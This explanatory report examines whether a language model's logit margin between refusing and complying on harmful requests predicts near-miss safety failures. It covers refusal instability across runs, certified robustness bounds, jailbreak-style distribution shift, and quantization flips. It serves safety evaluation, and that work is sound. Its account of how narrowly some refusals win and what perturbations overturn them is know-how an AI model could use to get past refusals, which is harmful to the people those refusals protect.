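# Reading a model's second choice as evidence about near-miss failures

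## How a model ranks its alternatives

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers train chat models for the public to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon.

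Safety tests usually keep only the model's finished reply, which either refuses or complies. But at every step, the model also computes a score for each token it does not pick. These scores distinguish a refusal that barely beat a compliant opening from one that beat it easily, even when the two refusals have identical text. Anyone who can see the scores can therefore ask how close a safe reply came to being unsafe, and whether the model later fails in the cases that were close. The answers depend on what "close" means, which in turn depends on how scores become choices.

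### From scores to probabilities

The raw score of a token is its logit, a real number that can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(i)/T)

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that equals 1 by default. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a logit of 1.2, "the" has 0.9, "your" has 0.1 and "that" has −0.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

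To compare two tokens, divide the formula for a by the formula for b. Both have the same sum underneath, so it cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = exp((z(a) − z(b))/T)

The difference z(a) − z(b) is the logit margin. Unless stated otherwise, it means the margin between the top token and the runner-up, the token with the second-highest score. In the textbook example the margin is 0.3, and exp(0.3) is about 1.35, which matches the probability ratio 0.44/0.33 up to rounding. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a logit of 6.0 means nothing on its own. At temperature 1 the margin also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can be calculated when a commercial service returns log-probabilities but not logits.

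Dividing every logit by the temperature scales the margins between tokens but doesn't change their order. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, "all" has a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

After the model scores the possible tokens, a decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. Software usually treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, since the temperature formula would divide by zero. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most deployed systems sample. Many samplers also discard the low-ranked tokens before drawing.

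### A refusal in three tokens

Suppose a user sends a harmful request and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens can open the reply. "I" (as in "I can't help with that") scores 6.0, "Sorry" scores 5.2 and "Sure" scores 3.0. The probabilities at three temperatures are:

| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 6.0 | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| "Sorry" | 5.2 | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.354 |
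| "Sure" | 3.0 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.118 |

The same scores give "Sure" about one chance in 500 at the low temperature and nearly one in eight at the high one. A common filter called top-p sampling, set to 0.95, would exclude it at temperature 1. The filter keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and "I" and "Sorry" together reach 0.967.

The top two tokens here both begin refusals, so the fairly small margin of 0.8 between them doesn't show how close the model is to complying. If "Sorry" overtook "I", the user would just get a differently worded refusal. Raising "Sorry" to 5.99 shrinks the top-two margin to 0.01, but the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.033 to 0.024. If "Sorry" instead keeps its original value and "Sure" is raised to 5.1, the top-two margin is still 0.8, but the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.22.

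The behaviour margin tracks compliance. It is the difference in score between two kinds of behaviour, each of which can begin with many different tokens. One way to compute it is to add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin each behaviour and take the logarithm of the ratio. With the original scores, this gives log(0.967/0.033), or about 3.4. Under greedy decoding, only the best token on each side matters, so the margin is 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0. Adding up the probabilities is better when the model samples, because equivalent wordings split a behaviour's probability among them.

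Real models can be more lopsided than the example. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports first-token probabilities for Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct, averaged over sets of harmful and harmless requests. "I" averaged 0.95 after harmful requests, while the most likely first token after harmless ones, "Here", averaged only 0.26. The paper scores refusal by the log-odds of the token "I", log(p/(1 − p)), a measure taken from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. A probability of 0.95 gives log-odds of about 2.9.

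This is a rough behaviour margin that treats one token as refusal and every other token as compliance. It works well enough for a model that nearly always opens its refusals with "I". In the three-token example it would give only 0.7, because it would count "Sorry" as compliance. It also makes the opposite error, counting "I can help with that" as a refusal because it begins with "I". Any behaviour margin depends on a list of which openings belong to which behaviour, and that list needs checking for each model.

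### Three meanings of "close"

Someone who asks whether the refusal above, with its behaviour margin of about 3, was close to compliance could be asking at least three questions, and these can have different answers for the same reply.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. They found many queries with a small but nonzero elicitation probability, often under 0.01, including queries that the model refused on most draws.

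The 0.033 for "Sure" is the probability that a reply opens with that word. An elicitation probability is measured over whole responses, so it may differ, because a reply can open with "Sure" and refuse a sentence later. If every reply that opened with "Sure" complied, a user who asked 100 times would have a 97% chance of at least one compliant reply at temperature 1, and about a 19% chance at temperature 0.5.

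Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label. Some of this variation was between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged those two labels, the average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is the better one for readers concerned about full compliance.

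Larsen's temperature results are a reason not to generalize too far from the three-token example. In that example, raising the temperature makes "Sure" more likely. In Larsen's data, raising it made the labels less consistent, but the models complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that sampling at high temperature produced less coherent text, which failed to engage with the request. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a higher temperature moves probability towards all the low-ranked ones, most of which don't begin a harmful response.

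**How large a perturbation would flip the choice?** A flip is a change in the chosen option after something disturbs the model or its input. Larsen uses the word more loosely, for any change of label between runs. For one greedy step, the threshold is exactly the logit margin. The runner-up wins once a disturbance raises its score relative to the top option's by more than that margin. In the example, "Sure" must gain more than 3.0 on "I" to win.

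Under greedy decoding, this kind of closeness can differ from the previous one. Suppose "Sure" scores 5.95, with "I" still at 6.0 and "Sorry" at 5.2. Greedy decoding picks "I" every time, so the chance that another draw fails is zero. Yet a shift of just over 0.05 would change the reply to "Sure", and switching to sampling at temperature 1 would produce "Sure" on about 40% of draws. With the original scores, "Sure" needs a large increase to win, but with sampling it still turns up once in 30 draws.

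Disturbances that small do occur, even when nobody changes the model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 replies by a large Qwen model to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The replies included 80 different texts, even though they were generated with greedy decoding, which is deterministic in theory. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

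The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits of the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 replies came out identical. Rounding errors are tiny, so the two continuations were presumably almost tied. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different choice at token 103 can change all the text after it.

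Larsen saw something similar with refusals. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts still got more than one label over five runs. This variation came from both rounding in the model and noise in the judge, and Larsen could not fully separate the two. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five replies that matched character for character, but the judge still gave inconsistent labels for nine of those prompts.

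The margin on a request's original wording does not show how similar another input would have to be to fail. Rewording the request changes all the logits at once, by an amount the margin does not determine. A paraphrase that reduces the margin by 4 can overturn a refusal with a margin of 3, while a refusal with a margin of 0.3 can remain a refusal under every paraphrase tested if the scores barely respond to wording.

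*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a quantity of this sort. It asks how often an input drawn from a specified distribution makes a particular token the model's top choice. Decoding is greedy, so each input either produces the token or doesn't, and the probability comes only from the distribution of inputs. The probabilities studied lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

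A probability like that holds only for the input distribution used to estimate it. Wu and Hilton point out that distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it later receives, can make rare bad inputs far more common. The worst case is a deliberate shift, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

A near miss is a case in which the model behaved acceptably but a small change, or another random draw, would have produced the failure. The term comes from safety engineering, and AI governance uses it a little differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as near misses events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. That definition includes a case in which a model gives dangerous instructions to someone who never uses them. This report counts the model's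 response in that case as a failure, and would call it a near miss only if the model had refused but could easily have complied.

### What would show that near misses predict failures

Near misses can help identify what causes failures, but they can mislead about how much each cause raises the risk. Road-safety research has found this with cars. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used records from the 100-Car study, which followed ordinary drivers in instrumented vehicles. The factors that contributed to near-crashes were largely those that contributed to crashes. Pooling the two kinds of event made the estimates more precise, because near-crashes are much more common, but it consistently underestimated how dangerous each factor was compared with an analysis of crashes alone. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates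 for Crashes* also gave qualified support for using near-crashes in place of crashes, limited to events of high and moderate severity.

To show that a language model's second choice predicts its failures, researchers would have to record a margin or an elicitation probability while the model is still behaving well, then observe failures on cases that played no part in the measurement. Cases with small margins should fail more often. The researchers would also have to follow up cases with large margins, because a signal that misses half the failures is a poor warning even if the cases it flags do fail. The failure has to be a change of behaviour, so a swap of "I" for "Sorry" doesn't count.

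The margin should also predict unstable labels better than simpler predictors do; otherwise it adds little. Larsen's classifier used surface features of the prompt, such as word length and the presence of words like "bomb". Given one prompt with an unstable label and one with a stable label, it ranked the unstable one higher 73% of the time.

Two of the works above set a good standard for checking estimates. Wu and Hilton gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, then compared the estimates with frequencies from more than four billion random inputs. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small sets of queries and tested them on separate sets up to several hundred times larger. However, their method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, so its successes are evidence that forecasts hold at larger scale, but not that they hold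 when the distribution changes. To show that near misses predict failures in use, researchers would also need to test the same measurements against other kinds of input, such as new phrasings, other languages, or jailbreaks written after the margins were measured.

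## What theory guarantees about a margin

A logit margin measures a gap between scores, not how much a user or attacker can change the input before the model's top choice changes. A guarantee about input changes also needs a limit on how fast the scores change with the input. Researchers can derive that limit from the network's weights or create one by adding random noise to the input. They developed both methods on image classifiers, which score a fixed set of labels and pick the highest-scoring one, much as a language model does with tokens under greedy decoding.

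### From a gap in scores to a distance between inputs

*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on the robustness of large pretrained models, proves that the top option stays on top if every score moves by less than half the margin. In the earlier three-token example, "I" led "Sure" by 3.0, so "Sure" cannot win if every score moves by less than 1.5.

To bring in the input, write m(x) for the difference between the logits of options a and b on input x. Suppose this difference never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous, and L is a Lipschitz bound. For any other input x′,

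m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The right-hand side stays positive as long as that distance is less than m(x)/L, so no smaller change can put b ahead of a. A margin of 3.0 with L = 10 gives a safe radius of 0.3. If the same L holds for every competitor, the runner-up sets the radius, because it has the smallest margin. If some scores respond faster than others, a third-placed option can be the closest threat.

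*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved a version that limits the movement of all the logits as a single vector. The safe radius is the margin divided by (√2 × L). The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top logit falls, the second rises by the same amount, and the others stay fixed.

A margin that is large relative to L rules out a nearby failure, but a small margin doesn't imply that there is one, because L is only an upper bound on how fast the scores can change, and they may never change that fast.

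How much this matters depends on how tight L is. In an ordinary small image network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, equivalent to changing several pixels by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attack algorithm fooled such a network with changes of median size 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimated that overstating L accounted for a factor of about 40.

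They got a much better result by adding √2 × c × L to every logit except the correct one during training, so the network could do well only if the correct logit led by enough to guarantee a radius of c. The median certified radius rose to 1.02. On a larger network trained on the SVHN dataset, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 96.4%, from 98.3% with ordinary training, and certified a radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test images.

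### The size of L in a language model

Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite, but it then depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. In measurements on ordinary text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, the growth was slower, at the fourth root. Even at that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the constant of an attention layer. The simplest way to bound a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, so the bound can grow very quickly with depth.

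Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz bound small by constraining the weights throughout training. Their largest models had 145 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An unconstrained baseline predicted the next token of internet text correctly 39.4% of the time, compared with 21.2% for a transformer with a bound of 10. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264. Dividing any realistic margin by that number gives a radius of effectively zero.

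The true constant may be far smaller than 10^264. Newhouse and colleagues found that their model operated far from the worst case. Its largest internal activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But the exact constant of a large network is computationally hard to find, and a guarantee needs an upper bound that someone can calculate.

Any edit to a prompt also adds, removes or replaces at least one whole character or token, whereas a pixel can become very slightly brighter. If the certified radius is shorter than the smallest shift such an edit can cause in the network's input, the guarantee covers only the original prompt.

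One remedy is to measure distance in edits. If a logit difference changes by at most 1 per edit, a margin of 2.5 stays positive after any two edits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers on this principle, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, they verified that 38.8% of test articles kept their correct label under any single edit and 13.9% under any two, so even the larger guarantee covers only two typos. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which are simpler than transformers.

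### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing avoids L altogether. Take any classifier, add random noise to the input many times, and let the classifier label each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within a radius of

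R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model gives the most common label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up label to a share p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that much probability to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.

Suppose p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.15 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is about −1.04. Their difference is about 1.88, and multiplying it by σ/2 = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.47.

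The reason is easiest to see with two labels. Changing the input by some distance shifts every noisy copy by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − distance/σ). That share stays above one half until the distance reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that these shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change there is some classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer flips.

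This is the only guarantee here that includes the runner-up, but its runner-up differs from a language model's second choice because the shares count votes over noisy inputs. If a classifier gives the same label a softmax probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy, p_A is 1, however close the second label came each time. In practice, Cohen and colleagues didn't estimate the runner-up's share. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which is safe but reduces the radius. In the worked example, R falls to 0.42.

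On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of test images. At a radius of 3.0, the figure was 12%. A change of size 1.0 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Large radii require many copies even when every copy gets the same label; a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence requires about 100,000.

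The certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to a single answer from the original classifier, and most language models are run to answer once. A developer who wanted the certificate to cover refusals would have to deploy the majority vote.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that bell-curve noise is ill-defined on a vocabulary of separate tokens. The numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary labels, so adding 0.3 to one doesn't produce a similar word. Methods for text instead mask words or replace them at random, and *CluCERT* (2025) defines its smoothed classifier as returning the label most likely to be predicted for sentences altered this way. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) explains that when the replacements are uniformly random, or always the same mask,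 the certificate depends only on how many tokens an attacker may change, not on which tokens the attacker picks, so the developer doesn't have to check every possible edit.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied this to safety detectors, language models that judge whether a request is harmful. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, they certified a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could substitute tokens only within a padded suffix. These guarantees apply to large models, but a user who rewords a request typically changes more than two tokens. The guarantees also cover only the detector's verdict, not what the chat model would write.

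### The same choices with a different margin

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 10 turns a margin of 3 into 30 but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens on any input. Greedy decoding therefore gives exactly the same replies, and the model is no harder to flip. The Lipschitz argument accounts for this because L also rises tenfold, which leaves the ratio m/L unchanged. A margin reported without L doesn't correct for this scaling.

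Rescaling the logits affects sampling, since multiplying them by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. A raw margin at a known temperature is therefore good evidence of how often another draw would differ, but poor evidence of how much the input would have to change to alter the greedy choice. Two chat models with refusal margins of 3 and 6 can require equally large input changes before their greedy choice switches from refusing to complying.

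Training can inflate margins in this way. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) notes that scaling up the final layer's weights raises every logit gap and lowers the training loss without moving any boundary between classes. To correct for this, the paper divides each gap by the distance between the two options' weight vectors in that layer. This gives the distance to the boundary in the network's last internal representation. How that distance relates to a distance between inputs depends on all the earlier layers.

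Researchers were already correcting for rescaling when they used margins to predict how well whole networks would perform on new examples. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, trained 756 image classifiers in three groups and tried to predict each one's generalization gap, the difference between its accuracy on training images and on test images. They estimated each training image's distance to the decision boundary at each of four layers, then divided it by the spread of that layer's activations to cancel the effect of scale. A linear formula based on 20 summary statistics of these distances explained 94%, 87% and 97% of the variation in the gap in the three groups, after adjustment for the number of statistics. On networks left out of the fitting, it explained 90%, 81% and 96%.

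The hidden layers mattered, since an earlier measure that used only output-layer margins explained about 73% in the first group. A user of a commercial language model can see only the output layer. A later test, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), found that the area under the margin distribution tracked relative test performance across 100 small networks. Both studies compared networks on familiar kinds of images. Like related work that estimates a model's accuracy without labels, their measures predict an overall error rate but don't identify which answers are fragile.

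### When the margin does track distance

Uniform rescaling doesn't change the order of a single model's margins, so a developer who doesn't know L might still use them to rank inputs from most to least fragile. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin is also closer to the decision boundary. The paper proves that this property is necessary and sufficient for margins to identify fragile inputs at every radius, meaning that some margin threshold perfectly separates the inputs where a change within that radius could flip the model's decision from those where no such change could.

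A Lipschitz bound guarantees only that an input's margin is at most L times its distance to the boundary, so an input with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary. With L = 10, for example, the bound allows one input to lie 0.1 from the boundary with a margin of 0.9 and another to lie 0.5 away with a margin of 0.2.

Whether real models are margin-consistent therefore has to be tested by experiment. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pixels. For each of 10,000 test images, they ran an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and used the size of the change it found as the distance to the boundary. They then ranked the images by distance and by margin, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

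| | 30 models | Two exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| AUROC for finding fragile images | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.67 and 0.83 |
| False alarms when catching 95% of fragile images | 12% to 33% | 83% for each |

AUROC is the probability that a score correctly ranks a randomly chosen fragile image against a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 0.5. An image counted as fragile if changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 could change the model's prediction.

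For most of these models, the margin was an excellent substitute for running an attack and required almost no extra computation. The two exceptions are still a serious warning, because their overall performance did not distinguish them from the others. One had the highest accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, at 93.7%, and the strength of the correlation did not depend on how robust a model was. A developer would have to run attacks on a sample of inputs to learn whether the margin was a good substitute for their model. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency arises when a network roughly preserves distances in the directions that lead to the boundary.

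The result is also limited to robustly trained models. In an ordinary image classifier, nearly every image lies close to the boundary, so there is little difference in distance to rank. The tests of this property used only images like those the models had trained on. No comparable measurement shows whether a chat model's refusal margin tracks the number of edits needed to overturn the refusal.

### A guarantee from measured changes

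Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, got a guarantee from margins without L, but it covers only a chosen set of changes. They used six mild ones, including a two-degree rotation and JPEG compression. A label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. They took about 1,000 unlabelled images, measured the largest such movement for each, and set a threshold that, say, 95% of those values did not exceed. A new image gets a certificate if its margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the probability that it gets a certificate and its label flips under one of these changes is at most 5%.

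The guarantee held in all 84 runs. At the 5% level, the method certified 23% of images on average, ranging from 1.2% in the hardest setting to 63.5% in the easiest. The 5% limit is a share of all images, so with 23% certified, the theorem alone would allow about one certified image in five to flip. Far fewer flipped in practice. Even in the worst run, only 0.3% of all images were certified and then flipped.

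In principle, this guarantee would suit language models better than the others. A developer could take a sample of prompts, apply a fixed set of rewordings to each, record the largest fall in the behaviour margin, and set the threshold from those falls. The proof would still hold, without noise votes or a bound on the network. Treating the changes as random noise would instead give a probability of flipping for each prompt. However, Kalita and Singh tested only image classifiers, and the guarantee would apply only to the chosen rewordings and to prompts from the same source as the sample.

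That last condition is the weak point. When Kalita and Singh corrupted the test images, the threshold from clean images certified at most 0.8% of them. None of the certified images flipped, but the theorem no longer applied because the corrupted images could have moved further than the clean ones.

Deliberate attacks are worse. The attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used searches for the closest image with a different label, so its altered images end up near the boundary, with small margins that a threshold would catch. Kalita and Singh used an attack that keeps altering the image after the label changes. At its strongest setting, an unaltered image had higher confidence than an attacked one in only about 2% of pairs. A low-confidence alarm would pass nearly all of those attacked images and stop the unaltered ones instead.

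## Whether small margins predict which answers flip

Most changes to a deployed model, such as compressing it, moving it to other hardware or serving it with other software, shift the logits a little in directions that nobody chose. These changes are a good test of whether small margins predict flips, because researchers can keep the input fixed, record every margin beforehand and then see which answers flip. The last section's bounds limit what a change can do even when an attacker picks the one most likely to flip an answer, whereas these experiments measure what undirected changes do in practice.

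The most common change in the experiments is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and computation. The rounding slightly changes every logit.

### Random noise on the logits

Suppose quantization adds noise to each logit, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The top option leads the runner-up by a gap g. After quantization, the gap is g plus the noise on the first logit minus the noise on the second. The variances of independent noises add, so this difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. The runner-up wins if the difference is below −g, which has probability

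P(flip) = Φ(−g/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x. With σ = 0.5, a gap of 0.1 flips 44% of the time, a gap of 1 about 8% of the time, and a gap of 3 about once in 100,000.

A model's overall flip rate is the average of this probability over all its gaps, and nearly all of it comes from gaps close to zero. For example, two models could have the same noise and an average gap of 3. In the first, every gap is 3, so one choice in 100,000 flips. In the second, a tenth of the gaps are 0.2 and the rest are about 3.3. Choices with the small gaps flip 39% of the time, so the overall rate is 3.9%, thousands of times higher than the first model's. Widening the large gaps would raise the second model's average gap but barely change its flip rate.

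For small noise, the overall flip rate is roughly ρ(0) × σ/√π, where ρ(0) is the density of gaps near zero. If 10% of a model's choices have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.5 flips about 3% of all its choices. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a more general version that holds even if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, as long as it shrinks gaps as often as it widens them. Across 372 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of language models, a median of 50.4% of the shifts to already small gaps shrank them.

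Using σ√2 for the noise in the gap between two logits assumes that their noise is independent. This can overstate the noise in the gap, because rounding that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Researchers don't need this assumption if they measure how much the gap changes and use the standard deviation of those changes, called one noise unit below, in place of σ√2.

### Stable accuracy, changed answers

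Developers have usually judged a compressed model by whether its benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this measure can miss many changed answers. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models and tested the compressed models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure excludes switches from one wrong answer to another.

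The switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled, which is odd because a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explained this with the "top margin", the difference in probability (not in logits) between the best and second-best options. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 2 70B had an average top margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit quantization scheme, 13.2% of its wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. This higher rate of change nearly made up for there being fewer wrong answers and for some of them changing to another wrong option.

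Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 social bias datasets in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, while the overall bias score stayed the same. The model's uncertainty strongly affected which responses switched.

### Finding the individual flips

A difference between group averages doesn't show that the margin can pick out individual flips. Several studies from 2026 tested this directly.

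Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which give each response a single score that developers use to train chat models or to choose the best of several replies. The margin is the difference between two responses' scores, and a flip reverses which one scores higher. Quantizing the models to 4 bits flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. In one case 119 decisions flipped, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

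Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins within two noise units. On the benchmark, the margin predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.927, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Token choices give similar results. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, ran a small Qwen model on school maths problems and compared its 8-bit and 4-bit choices at 36,724 steps. The choices differed at 3.79% of steps. The margin predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.928 for entropy, which measures how spread out the whole distribution is. The 15% of steps with the smallest margins contained 94% of the flips, whereas the 15% with the highest entropy contained 78%. In this model, the runner-up's score therefore predicted flips better than general uncertainty did. The margins came from the 4-bit version, so a deployed system could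 use them without running the 8-bit version.

In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used margins to predict flips in two diffusion language models, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.939. These models start from a row of blanks and can fill several at once instead of writing from left to right. At each step, an uncompressed copy scored the same partial text, so earlier differences could not affect the comparison. When margins were below 0.1, 47% of choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the noise model predicts for a tie. With its scale fitted to the data, the bell-curve formula's predictions differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other.

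Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, used two models built to pick one option from a fixed list, such as a list of possible intents behind a customer's message. They sorted 31,275 questions by the probability of the top option, which is related to the margin but not the same. The table compares their results with the others.

| Test | Fragile group | Share of all choices | Share of flips |
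|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 4-bit | Smallest margins | 15% | 94% |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland, 9B model, four formats | Top probability below 0.7 | 16.3% | 86% to 100% |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland, 27B model, four formats | Top probability below 0.7 | 17.7% | 79% to 99% |
| Shewale and colleagues, 8B reward model, NF4 format | Within two noise units | 7.0% | 100% |
| Shewale and colleagues, 0.6B reward model, NF4 format | Within two noise units | 24.9% | 97.7% |
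| Shewale and colleagues, 0.6B reward model, FP4 format | Within two noise units | 64.1% | 95.6% |

The last row, which covers a harder set of pairs, is weak evidence. A group containing 64% of all choices would contain most of the flips even if margins barely predicted them. The other rows are much better evidence, because most of their flips fall in a quarter of the choices or fewer.

Most choices with small margins don't flip. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, only about a quarter of the steps in the 15% group flipped. Measuring the margin more accurately can't remove all of these false alarms, because undirected noise flips even an exact tie only half the time.

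### Changing the noise or the gaps

The noise model also predicts that flips become rarer with less noise or fewer near ties. Studies of tiny rounding errors, like those in the Thinking Machines experiment, have tested both predictions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the arithmetic precision of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it answered maths problems with greedy decoding on several computing configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged between configurations in BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

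The first figure is high because it counts whole replies. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that changing only how the software grouped its calculations altered between 60% and 69% of replies of up to 128 tokens, while an identical rerun altered none of 60. A steady flip rate of 0.7% to 0.9% per token would produce that result. But flips need not be spread evenly. When the 4-bit model in the study by Khan and colleagues wrote freely, it first departed from the 8-bit text at a median of about the second token. At an even flip rate of 3.79% per token, half the replies would still have matched after 17 tokens, so the openings of these maths solutions were especially prone to flips.

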